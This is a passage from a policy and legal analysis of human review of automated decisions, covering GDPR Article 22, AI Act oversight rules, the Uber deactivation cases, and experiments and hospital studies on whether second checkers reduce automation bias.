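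Under European guidelines on the article, human review must be more than a "token gesture". *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on Dutch case law, explains that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft adds that the reviewer should consider all relevant data, including facts the algorithm did not have. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the human assessor notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day.

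The Dutch authority also discusses a "team-in-the-loop" of several assessors, mostly for reasons other than catching errors. One member may understand the subject and another the algorithm, or the team may share the mental strain of difficult decisions. Sharing the strain means that no assessor is solely responsible, which could also encourage social loafing.

In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that there had been meaningful human intervention in Uber's decisions to close four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, the law firm De Clercq reports. Uber's software had detected suspicious activity. The company told the court that a specialised team investigated such signals and that two of the team's employees had to agree before closing an account. The court accepted this explanation.

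In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had interviewed the remaining driver before closing the account, which the court considered enough to make real human intervention plausible.

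The court didn't rule out that two employees could provide meaningful intervention. Uber lost because it could not show what its employees had done, and naming a second employee on the decision didn't help. The interview was better evidence because it gave the driver a chance to give the employees information the software didn't have. Similarly, in a podcast that Leiden University's *Human in the loop* summarises, Fink says she thinks people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but can give those affected the hearing they are entitled to. An organisation with two employees available might therefore do better to have one of them talk to the driver.

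Mistakes about Article 22 can lead to large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost 825 million euros over automated deactivations, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by its French counterpart, CNIL. The fine concerned temporary blocks for suspected fraud and deactivations for low ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had taken part in either, so the case doesn't show how much a second reviewer counts.

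The EU Court of Justice's judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, suggests that a second signature is even weaker proof of human involvement. As Laux and Ruschemeier read it, Article 22 of the GDPR can apply when a final decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, rests decisively on an automated one, even if a bank employee had the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation can meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still make what the GDPR counts as an automated decision. A decision could therefore count as automated despite a four-eyes check if the drafter follows the score and the approver follows the drafter. A statement of reasons that discusses evidence the system never had would be much better proof of human involvement.

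### Confirming a match and approving reasons

The rules and proposals differ in what they expect of a second person:

| Text | Task of the second person | Can this person know the first one's answer? | Record | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Verify and confirm an identification | Unclear | Two verifications, possibly just in a log | From December 2027, with exemptions |
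| AI Act, Article 14(4)(b) | None, as it requires only awareness of automation bias | Not relevant | No record of a second check | From December 2027 for the same class of systems |
| EDPS checklist | Independently oversee a high-stakes decision | Unclear | Rates of agreement and disagreement | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | None, but whoever intervenes must be able to change the decision | Not addressed | Evidence that a person influenced the outcome | Yes, already |
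| De Cooman's proposal | Approve the decision and its reasons | Yes, necessarily | The statement of reasons | No |

The stewards at the stadium only have to check whether the man at the gate is the man in the photograph. Suppose he is, but his ban ended last month and nobody has updated the list. Both stewards correctly confirm the match, so the stadium has followed Article 14(5), but it turns away someone who has a right to come in. If a second person had to approve written reasons for turning him away, those reasons would have to include a ban still in force, and the approver could check its end date.

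## Experiments with pairs and groups using the same automated aid

De Cooman's proposal works only if a second person is less likely than the first to trust the AI system too much. In a footnote, he lists studies of aircrews and teams that compare people who share an automated aid with people who use it alone. In the most direct of these comparisons, a second person made no measurable difference. Later experiments in Berlin found that people check an automated system less when they know that someone else is checking it too, which is a likely reason for that result. Experiments on groups that discuss advice have produced conflicting results on whether groups follow wrong advice more or less often than individuals do.

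### Two-person crews in a flight simulator

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Skitka describes experiments she ran with Kathleen Mosier and others in the 1990s. Students flew simulated flights on a computer, using a joystick to keep the aircraft on target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and an automated aid prompted them to do so.

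The students knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid gave no prompt at six events, so a student who relied on it would make an error of omission. Six prompts were wrong, for example because the gauge was not in its red zone, and a student who obeyed one made an error of commission. Students could have avoided all these errors by looking at another part of the same screen.

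In a first experiment with 80 students, those who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, compared with 0.18 for those who had no aid. The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

A second experiment tested whether another person would catch those errors. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in 48 crews of two. The pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the screen while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Both were responsible for noticing events.

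On average, participants made 1.85 errors of omission and 3.25 of commission, out of six possible of each kind. Crews did not differ significantly from individuals on either. In the journal version of the study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick conclude that teams and solo performers were equally likely to make either kind of error.

Two independent checkers would have done much better. Someone who makes 3.25 of six possible errors of commission follows 54% of the wrong prompts. If a second person also follows 54% of them, independently of the first, both will follow only 29% (0.54 × 0.54), or fewer than two of the six. With 48 crews and 48 individuals, the experiment would very probably have detected a benefit that large, but it could have missed a much smaller one.

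Skitka also tried three remedies that don't require a second person. Telling students that they must verify every prompt had no significant effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two typical errors and how to avoid them did help. Students who had this training made 2.59 errors of commission, compared with 3.84 after the usual instructions, but they made just as many errors of omission. The training helped more than adding a second person did in this experiment. So the awareness of automation bias that the AI Act asks for may do some good, at least when someone teaches it properly.

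The crews were an imperfect test of a four-eyes check. The participants were students, and the co-pilot had sums to do and could only speak up, because the pilot pressed the buttons. A parallel NASA study found that crews of professional pilots made automation errors too, but it had no pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

### Social loafing in a simulated chemical plant

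The crew experiment counted errors without recording how closely each person watched the instruments, so it could not show whether crew members had tried less hard. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, of the Technical University of Berlin, measured this directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. They gave 36 people three jobs in a simulated chemical plant. Two of the jobs, ordering chemicals and changing coolant, kept them busy. The third was to monitor an automated system that reported the state of a reaction chamber, such as "temperature high", and how the system would respond. To check a report fully, a participant had to click on two readings, and the report disappeared after five seconds if the participant did nothing.

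Some participants worked alone. Others learned that a partner at the next desk was monitoring the same system, and that only the pair's joint result would count. A partition separated the partners, and they were not allowed to talk. Neither was told if the other found an error. The session lasted 48 minutes and included 144 reports.

| Who checked | Reports fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| A person working alone | 112 |
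| One partner in a pair | 85 |
| At least one of the two partners | 125 |
| At least one of two people, if each worked as hard as a person alone (calculated) | 137 |

The last row assumes that the two people choose which reports to check independently of each other. If so, a second person who worked as hard as someone alone would have added about 25 checked reports. The real pairs added 13, so they lost roughly half of the possible gain to social loafing.

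Cymek and colleagues explain the loafing with a theory that people put effort into a shared task only to the extent that they expect it to affect the result. One diligent person can check every report, so a partner may reasonably feel unnecessary. People working in pairs also checked slightly less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more.

The check was blinded, so neither partner saw the other's results, but both still made less effort. The two stewards who confirm a face match at the stadium could also make less effort, even if they work at separate screens.

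The data don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. The pairs' lead of 13 reports was not statistically significant, but an experiment with 36 people could easily miss a real gain of that size. The automated system also never failed during the session, so the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many errors they caught.

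### What the promise of individual feedback changed

In that experiment, nobody expected feedback on their individual performance. Two other Berlin studies varied this. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) divided 46 participants into three groups. One group worked alone, one worked with partners, and one worked with partners and knew that the researchers would track each person's monitoring and report it back to them. Partners who expected no feedback checked the system less than either of the other groups and were more likely to miss unexpected failures.

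Cymek then ran two larger tests of the idea in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Partners who expected to be evaluated only as a team each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and together they did no better than one person. Partners who expected individual feedback each found about as many failures as people working alone, and together they did better than one person.

A 25% drop would not usually cancel the gain from a second person. Suppose someone working alone finds 60% of failures. Each partner then finds 45%, and if their misses are independent, the pair finds about 70% (1 − 0.55 × 0.55). In general, if a person alone finds a share *p*, the pair finds 1 − (1 − 0.75*p*)². This falls to *p* or below only when *p* is at least 8/9, or about 89%. So either people working alone found nearly every failure, which left little for a partner to add, or the partners tended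 to miss the same failures. The pairs may also have had a modest advantage that the experiments were too small to detect.

The feedback was due only after the session, so it could not have taught anyone to monitor better. It did lead participants to expect that someone would know how much they personally had done. Promising individual feedback seems an easy way to get more work from a second person, though the participants worked for less than a day and knew that researchers were studying them. Staff who receive the same monthly report for years may stop reading it.

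### Groups that discuss an AI prediction

Colleagues who discuss a case might correct each other's trust in a machine. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this with 326 online workers in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* The workers read profiles of real defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US states have used to assess this risk.

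Ninety-three participants decided alone. The others formed 92 groups, which discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer. The researchers had planned groups of three, but some people dropped out, leaving 43 groups with only two members. After practising on cases with feedback, everyone judged six defendants and earned 40 cents for each correct answer.

After discussion, groups followed wrong predictions 68% of the time, compared with 53% for individuals. But groups also rejected fewer correct predictions, 24% compared with 37%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Groups were right in 57.8% of cases and individuals in 55.3%, a difference that was not significant.

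They cancelled out because COMPAS was right about only 57% of the defendants from whom the researchers drew the cases. If the system had been right 90% of the time and people had relied on it as they did here, groups would have been right in about 72% of cases (0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.32) and individuals in about 61%. People would probably rely more on a better system, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, they show how having officials discuss cases could make an office more accurate overall while letting through a larger share of the system's mistakes, and the higher overall accuracy would not help a claimant whom the system had wrongly refused.

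The way groups used the prediction may explain this. In the chat logs, many groups began with the prediction and then argued about whether it made sense. Others used it to settle disagreements, as when one member wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". Groups that settle disagreements this way let the system decide the cases where people have doubts.

Groups were also more confident than individuals when they correctly rejected a wrong prediction, at 4.09 points on a five-point scale compared with 3.81. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups overruled the system when one member had a strong contrary opinion, and followed it when all the members had weak ones. Groups were also fairer by one measure. Individuals judged Black defendants correctly 48.4% of the time, 14 percentage points less often than White defendants, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. Four other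 measures of fairness showed no significant difference between groups and individuals.

This result is older and comes from a weak system. COMPAS gave participants a prediction without any argument for it. Current AI systems can usually explain their answers fluently, which might make groups more trusting or give them more to disagree with. The participants were also anonymous strangers with no training in criminal justice. In a test without the AI prediction, people were right about these defendants only 47.5% of the time, so they had little reason to trust their own judgement.

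To make groups more critical, the same team later added a chatbot, built on a large language model, to argue the other side in the discussion (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*). Groups relied on the AI prediction more appropriately when the chatbot challenged that prediction and replied to what members said, but it had no significant effect when it challenged the group's majority opinion. This suggests that someone whose job is to find an innocent explanation for the concrete suppliers' prices should challenge the AI flag itself, whatever the investigators think.

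People who had worked with the most successful version of the chatbot performed best but gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings. An agency that asked its staff which kind of check they preferred might well abandon the most effective one.

### Evidence that groups rely on advice less

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found the opposite pattern in an experiment with 46 students. The students solved 19 logic puzzles with what looked like a chatbot, some working alone and others in six groups of four. The researchers had written its answers in advance, making 13 right and six wrong. The first nine were right, to build trust.

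Every student answered each puzzle alone before seeing the chatbot's answer. Some groups then saw that answer and discussed it for two minutes. The other groups first discussed the puzzle for a minute, then had another minute to consider the chatbot's answer.

Groups were less likely than individuals to replace a correct answer with a wrong one from the chatbot. They solved 75% to 79% of the puzzles correctly, while individuals with the chatbot solved 69%, about the same as the chatbot alone. Groups that talked before seeing the chatbot's answer were the least likely to be misled by it. But their final answers were slightly less accurate than those of groups that saw it first, perhaps because they had less time to benefit from its correct answers. There were only six groups, so none of this is strong evidence.

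Pairs also resist advice from other people. When students estimate quantities such as the percentage of households with pets, an individual who sees someone else's estimate typically moves about a third of the way towards it, while a pair moves only about a fifth of the way. Some of this resistance is sensible, because if every person's opinion deserves equal weight, an adviser deserves half the weight when advising one person and a third when advising two. Pairs should therefore give advice two thirds of the weight that individuals give it, which is about what they do.

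Pairs discount advice just as much when their own estimate is no better than an individual's. They seem to assume that two people judge better than one, and they don't notice when they share a bias or when the first number anyone mentioned has influenced them both. Pairs whose members write down separate estimates before talking tend to be more accurate, but they are no more resistant to advice. Resisting advice can protect a pair from a bad proposal, but it can also make them rely too little on a good one.

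| Experiments | Own answer before the advice? | Source of the advice | Pay for accuracy? | Groups compared with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | No | Risk tool, right on about 57% of cases | Yes | Followed wrong advice more |
| Natali and colleagues | Yes, each member alone | Simulated chatbot, right on 68% | None described | Gave up right answers less |
| Estimates of quantities | Yes, at least as a pair | Another person or pair | Yes | Gave advice less weight |

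Pay can't explain the split in results, because the online workers who relied more on advice and the estimators who relied less were both paid more for accurate answers. The quality of the advice doesn't explain it well either, because groups followed COMPAS, which gave the worst advice, more than individuals did.

The order of events is a more likely explanation. Where groups relied less on advice, people had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The groups in the reoffending experiment saw the prediction together with the profile, and many started their discussion from the prediction. The kind of task probably matters too. A group member who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, which makes the chatbot's error obvious. Group members can't prove to each other in a chatroom that a defendant will not reoffend, so a group that disagrees has more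 use for the prediction as a tiebreaker.

The results may also differ partly because the researchers measured reliance on wrong advice differently. Natali and colleagues counted automation bias only when people abandoned a correct answer. The reoffending experiment counted any agreement with a wrong prediction as overreliance, even when the group would have been wrong without help. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same task to individuals and groups and vary only whether they answer before seeing the advice.

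### When the extra advisers are also AI

An agency short of staff might want a second AI model to check the first. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied 348 people who received advice from one, three or five AI models. Depending on the task, participants judged whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. They answered, read each model's advice with a short explanation, and could then change their answer.

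Advice from three models helped people a little more than advice from one. On the income task, people with three models were right about 74% of the time, compared with 71% for people with one. Accuracy also rose on the dating task, but it did not rise significantly on the reoffending task. Five models did no better than three.

Each model was right on exactly 70% of the cases, but all of them were trained on the same 500 examples, so they could easily make the same mistake. When they did, people found it hard to reject. The table shows how often participants who had been right at first kept their answer when at least two of the three models were wrong.

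| Task | Two of the three models wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 75% | 42% |
| Dating | 65% | 32% |

Following a unanimous panel was reasonable, because the models were right more often when they all agreed, and people who had started with a wrong answer benefited from switching. Some participants said they treated the majority as a kind of vote count, and others wrote that repeated similar opinions felt like pressure. Giving the models human names, faces and a chatty tone had no significant effect on accuracy or on how much people relied on them.

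When one of five models disagreed with the other four, people were less likely to switch to the majority's answer on the reoffending and dating tasks. The drop on the income task was not statistically significant. But when the models split three to two, people were no more accurate than they had been before any advice, and Tsuchiya and Baba think the split confused them.

A second model would therefore be most useful to an agency when it disagrees with the first and the official sees the disagreement. If the agency shows only the answers the models agree on, the official misses the best warning available. Agreement should count for less when the models come from the same developer or were trained on the same data. A benefits office that ran two models on the same wrong income figure would get two confident but wrong refusals.

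An approver might react similarly when the AI system and the drafter agree, because this looks like two opinions in favour. If the drafter simply followed the system, there is only one. The experiment did not mix human and AI advisers, so it cannot show how strongly this would affect an approver.

### From partners to a drafter and an approver

The partners in Berlin did the same job at the same time. A drafter and an approver work in turn, so the approver has a further excuse to make less effort because a competent colleague has already worked through the case. Cymek and Manzey have since tested sequential checks, which better indicate how much effort drafters and approvers make.

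The promise of individual feedback should transfer fairly well to four-eyes checks, because it changed how much effort people made and did not depend on them sitting side by side. Neither a signature on a decision nor the stadium's log provides such feedback. An agency that plants errors to test its approvers, as the EDPS checklist suggests, could also tell each approver privately how many they had found, and drafters need the same kind of feedback.

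Unlike the co-pilots, an approver can also block a decision, but this may not be enough. In the reoffending experiment, every member of a group could block an answer by refusing to agree, and some groups broke the deadlock by deferring to the machine. A drafter and an approver who disagree when short of time might do the same. The arbitration procedure should therefore send the file to a third person and not count the AI proposal as a vote.

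The results on the order of events support asking approvers to form a view of the claim before they see the proposal. They are weaker evidence on the statement of reasons, because nobody in these experiments had to defend a decision in writing. Officials also know the law and have minutes or hours for a case, while the students had seconds. But the students could check the aid much more easily, because the gauge that proved it wrong was on the screen in front of them, whereas an approver has to go and look for the payslip. Even so, crews of two followed the aid about as often as people flying alone.

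## Experiments and hospital studies of a second checker who sees the first result

In two experiments published in 2022, Cymek and Manzey had people inspect the quality of chemical products, either alone or one after the other.

In one experiment, the second checkers did not know what their partner had found. They made as much effort as people working alone, and the pairs caught nearly every defect. In the other, reported in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a later study from the same university, the second checkers could see that their partner made almost no mistakes. They checked less and less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone did, but the pairs still did better than a single checker.

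If people make an effort only where they expect it to matter, good drafters may make approvers careless. In the benefits office, a drafter who catches 90% of the AI system's 50 errors in 1,000 drafts leaves five, and an approver who sees one error in every 200 drafts may well stop expecting any.

Partners can loaf even when the check is blinded, as those who monitored the simulated plant did without seeing each other's results. But an open check gives people an additional reason to relax, which gets stronger with every correct result they see. Loafing is impossible when people don't know they have a partner. *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which 16 novices looked for weapons and other targets in airport scans that they saw for half a second. Corbett and Munneke paired up people's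 separate estimates afterwards and found a large improvement in detection.

### Checking after a reliable robot

The figures in *Lean back or lean in?* fit the detection-rate formula, although the first checker was a robot. In the experiment, 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The software blurred each picture except for a small window that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students looked at and for how long.

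Some students worked alone. Others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected, with red marks on the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session but missed five in the last quarter, for a total of 91 out of 96 (94.8%).

Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students checking after the robot found 3.3. The second checker's detection rate on what the robot missed was therefore 66%, compared with 84% for someone working alone:

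**96 × (1 − 0.948) × (1 − 0.66) ≈ 1.7 defects left**

A second checker as attentive as the students working alone would have missed 0.8 defects, so the loss of attention doubled the number that got through. But the robot alone missed five, and a person who missed 16% of all 96 defects would have let about 15 through.

If an approver in the benefits office lost attention in the same proportion, the detection rate would fall from 40% to about 31%. About 21 wrong decisions would remain instead of 18, compared with 30 if there were no approver. Loafing probably wouldn't lower the rate to 10%, the figure in the worst rows of the earlier table, unless something else also went wrong, such as a draft that made a wrong income figure look right.

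The students who worked after the robot appeared to be working hard. Both groups looked at nearly all of each board, took their time and rated their own effort as high. The researchers suspect that the robot's partners moved the window as diligently as the others but paid less attention to what it revealed. Time stamps, which Laux and Ruschemeier suggest as evidence of inattention, would not identify an approver who scrolls through the whole file while thinking about something else.

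Lack of practice might also explain part of the difference. The students working alone had spent three quarters of the session finding every defect themselves, while the robot's partners had only seen defects that were already marked. An approver who reads finished drafts all year and never decides a claim from the beginning may get out of practice in the same way.

### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have used open second checks for decades. Many require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it, especially if the drug is dangerous or the patient is a child. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses.

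The hospital required an independent check for most drugs. Two nurses were supposed to verify the drug, the dose calculation and the amount in the syringe separately, without telling each other what they expected to find. The policy explained this at length, with a flow chart. A second nurse took part in 93.5% of the 3,563 administrations that required one, but only 36 of the checks (1% of those required) were independent. Nearly all the others were what Westbrook and colleagues call primed checks, in which one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check, such as the name of the drug.

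An auditor counting signatures would have thought the policy was working very well. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, likewise notes that records can show that two nurses completed a check but not that either of them thought about it. The review lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses don't follow the rules.

A reviewer then compared what the observers had seen with the patients' charts, without knowing which doses two nurses had checked. Apart from timing, any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, so most errors were minor.

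| | Check required: one nurse | Check required: two nurses | Check optional: one nurse | Check optional: two nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 231 | 3,332 | 1,161 | 416 |
| Doses with at least one error | 42% | 41% | 34% | 26% |

Where the hospital required a second nurse, having one made no significant difference to how often errors occurred or how serious they could have been. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with two nurses, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is possible. The study also included too few independent checks to show whether those would have worked.

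Where double-checking was optional, it was associated with 29% lower odds of an error, mainly because there were fewer wrong doses. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they were unsure of something in particular. A colleague who is told about a specific doubt knows what to look at. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, and nurses with time to fetch a colleague may make fewer mistakes anyway.

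A benefits office could copy this by letting drafters ask for a second opinion when they have doubts. That would not replace a four-eyes check, because a drafter who relies too much on the AI system usually has no doubts.

The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, or 107 hours per thousand doses. Westbrook and colleagues estimate that the checks cost the hospital about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year, which it could have spent on other safety measures.

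### How good is the other hospital evidence?

Before the Sydney results appeared, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. They rated only three studies as good. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no significant link, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the double-checking rule. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether checks were independent or primed.

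In the good study without a significant result, 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient after researchers had planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Of the pairs told to double-check, 33% noticed the wrong dose, compared with 9% of the others. All of the double-checking pairs noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. The differences are large, but the trial was small and the two groups handled different drugs, so the nurses may have been more alert to one drug than to the other.

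Nurses found more of the planted errors in independent checks than in primed ones, which supports blinding, though the evidence comes from very few cases. Some second nurses also did harm by wrongly reassuring or hurrying a partner who had voiced a concern. An approver who tells a hesitant drafter that the system is usually right would have the same effect.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, accepts that good studies are scarce but thinks hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. This is reasonable, since a review of mostly primed or poorly described checks provides little evidence about independent ones. But if nurses with a clear policy and a flow chart almost never check independently, a hospital can't assume it gets the benefits of independent checks just because its rules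 require them.

Simulations suggest how checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, hospital staff made 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't notice the error. In the other 15, the check apparently did not cover that step. Participants in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, typically completed only one of the seven items on the double-check list, and fewer than half checked the dose. An office can fix omissions by making the approver work through a list, but a list won't help an approver who checks the right step and still misses the mistake.

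There is also little evidence from other industries. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues searched for quantitative studies of two-person checks outside healthcare and found nine, four of them about proofreading.

### Answering before the AI does

The first answer people see or reach tends to influence how they use later information. If they see the AI's answer first, they may anchor on it and adjust too little, but if they reach their own answer first, they may become attached to it and dismiss good advice.

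Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, ran online experiments that varied whether people saw an AI's answer before or after giving their own. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. In the experiment closest to the approver's situation, 86 people each judged 40 pairs without help and 40 with the AI's answer next to the photographs. For another 40, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and they could then change their answer.

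People kept their first answer 84% of the time when it was correct and the AI wrongly contradicted it, and 41% of the time when it was wrong and the AI rightly contradicted it. They were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted correct advice. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying the advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance.

That conclusion depends on looking only at cases in which people saw the advice. Their figures for all cases, recalculated here as error rates, look different:

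| | AI's answer shown from the start | Own answer first, AI's shown only if different |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer wrong when the AI was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Final answer wrong when the AI was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Final answer right overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

People who answered first ended up with the AI's wrong answer more often. In 26% of the cases where the AI was wrong, they had already made the same mistake on their own, so no disagreement prompted them to look again. In another 12%, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. Each person saw only three wrong AI answers in each arrangement, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and the difference in overall accuracy was not significant. Still, answering first does not protect against mistakes that people and the AI both tend to make.

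In another experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer whenever they wanted. They asked in about 27% of cases and then followed it more than people who saw it automatically. They presumably asked when they were unsure, which is also when a wrong answer is most persuasive. An approver who could open the draft at any time might likewise read it first in the hardest cases.

A third version always showed the AI's answer and let 77 people request a score for how similar the faces were. They requested it in 13% of cases and followed the AI less often in those cases. Kokje and colleagues think the participants were already sceptical in those cases and that the score did not change their minds. The score also made them no more accurate, perhaps because a percentage doesn't explain why two faces match.

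### A second person only when the human and the AI disagree

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which the people who judge a case never see the AI's answer. One person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person judges the case and settles it.

The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI. If each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a* and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right with probability *pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*ap*. The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person agrees with the first, and where the first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person agrees with the AI.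 With two people who are each right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the majority would be right about 83% of the time.

Berger and colleagues simulated the confirmation tree using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgements on matters such as skin lesions, fake videos and the risk of rearrest. They combined the AI's answers with those of people who had judged without help, and compared the results with the judgements of people who had received the AI's advice. The confirmation tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

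Accuracy with the tree was about 10 points higher than with ordinary advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points lower when it was wrong. The tree did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. On these figures, it would do only as well as ordinary advice if the AI were right about 53% of the time, provided that all mistakes matter equally.

The way people handled disagreements explains both effects. When advised people disagreed with the AI, they usually kept their own answer. They adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong. The second person in the tree had no answer to defend and sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but rejected its wrong answers only 47% of the time, because people and the AI often found the same cases hard.

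A benefits office should therefore be wary of using the tree in place of a four-eyes check. If the first official also mistook the back payment for regular income, the official and the system would agree on the refusal and nobody else would open the file. An approver is there to catch this kind of shared error. The tree might suit an office that can't afford to have every decision approved and would otherwise rely on one official with AI advice.

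Berger and colleagues also found that the second person's skill matters a great deal. With a high performer as the second person, low performers gained 17 points over working with AI advice, and high performers gained almost six. With a low performer, everyone did slightly worse than with AI advice. An office with few experts would do better to have them settle disputes than to spread them evenly over the queue. Adding a person also doesn't help much when people are bad at the task. The tree did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all from a dataset in which people could hardly tell real hotel reviews from fake ones.

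### What an approver can do before opening the draft

Radiologists and fingerprint examiners can check each other's work without seeing the first result because each only has to report a result. An approver who must also approve the reasons for a decision has to read the draft at some point, though an office can delay this.

An organisation could ask approvers to record a provisional view from the original file before they open the AI proposal and the draft. Kokje and colleagues tested something similar with AI answers, but not with a colleague's written draft. If approvers judged benefit claims the way the study's participants judged faces, this would create many disputes. If 30 of 1,000 drafts were wrong, the approvers' provisional views would differ from 22 of the wrong drafts and 103 of the correct ones. After reading the drafts, they would still object to 19 wrong ones and 42 correct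 ones.

If the approver's view always prevailed, the office would correct 19 wrong decisions but overturn 42 right ones. Objections should therefore go to a third official for arbitration, who could settle about 61 files. Approvers might also drop more of their mistaken objections if the draft gave good reasons than they did when an AI showed them only "match" or "mismatch".

Instructions alone will probably not make approvers form their own view before reading the draft. The Sydney nurses slipped into the quicker routine, and Strigini and colleagues feared that X-ray specialists would do the same. Software could keep the draft closed until the approver enters a view, but an approver in a hurry could enter "refuse" every time just to open it.

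A narrower rule would be harder to evade. It could require the approver to work out the claimant's monthly income from the payslips before the software shows the drafter's figure, much as the hospital wanted both nurses to calculate the dose. The planted errors in the simulated-patient trial offer some support for this, although it was small. The rule would expose the back payment if the approver noticed that the payment appeared only once. It would help little in the case of the concrete suppliers, because the investigators recorded the prices correctly but may have misinterpreted them.

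An office can also have someone decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the proposal, the draft or the final decision. Cymek and Manzey's blinded experiment gives some reason to expect that this person would work hard, although its second checker checked products routinely. A sample also protects only the claimants in it. If 30 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, a 5% sample will contain one or two of them on average. Sampling is mainly useful for estimating how many errors approvers miss, and the office would have to pool samples over many months to do that. Even then, the estimate would leave out errors that the second decision repeats, such as those caused by a payslip missing from the file.

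## Experiments on accountability and on reviewing reasons

De Cooman's check makes the drafter answerable to someone and gives the approver written reasons to examine. Either might reduce overreliance where simply adding a person does not. But research on AI explanations casts doubt on the value of written reasons. Romeo and Conti reviewed studies with a total of 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations can make an AI system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff who knew little about AI. Getting people to put more effort into checking worked better.

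Most of that research is about explanations the AI system produces. In a four-eyes check, the approver reads reasons that a colleague has signed, and the value of those reasons as evidence depends on who wrote them and when.

### Three things that "reasons" can mean

The statement of reasons that EU law requires could look the same in three different cases. A drafter in the benefits office might work out the claimant's income from the payslips and note the grounds for a decision before opening the AI proposal. The drafter might instead read the proposal, accept it and then write a justification. Or a language model might write the justification and the drafter might only sign it, much as referees in Nevada's unemployment appeals sign rulings that an AI system has drafted.

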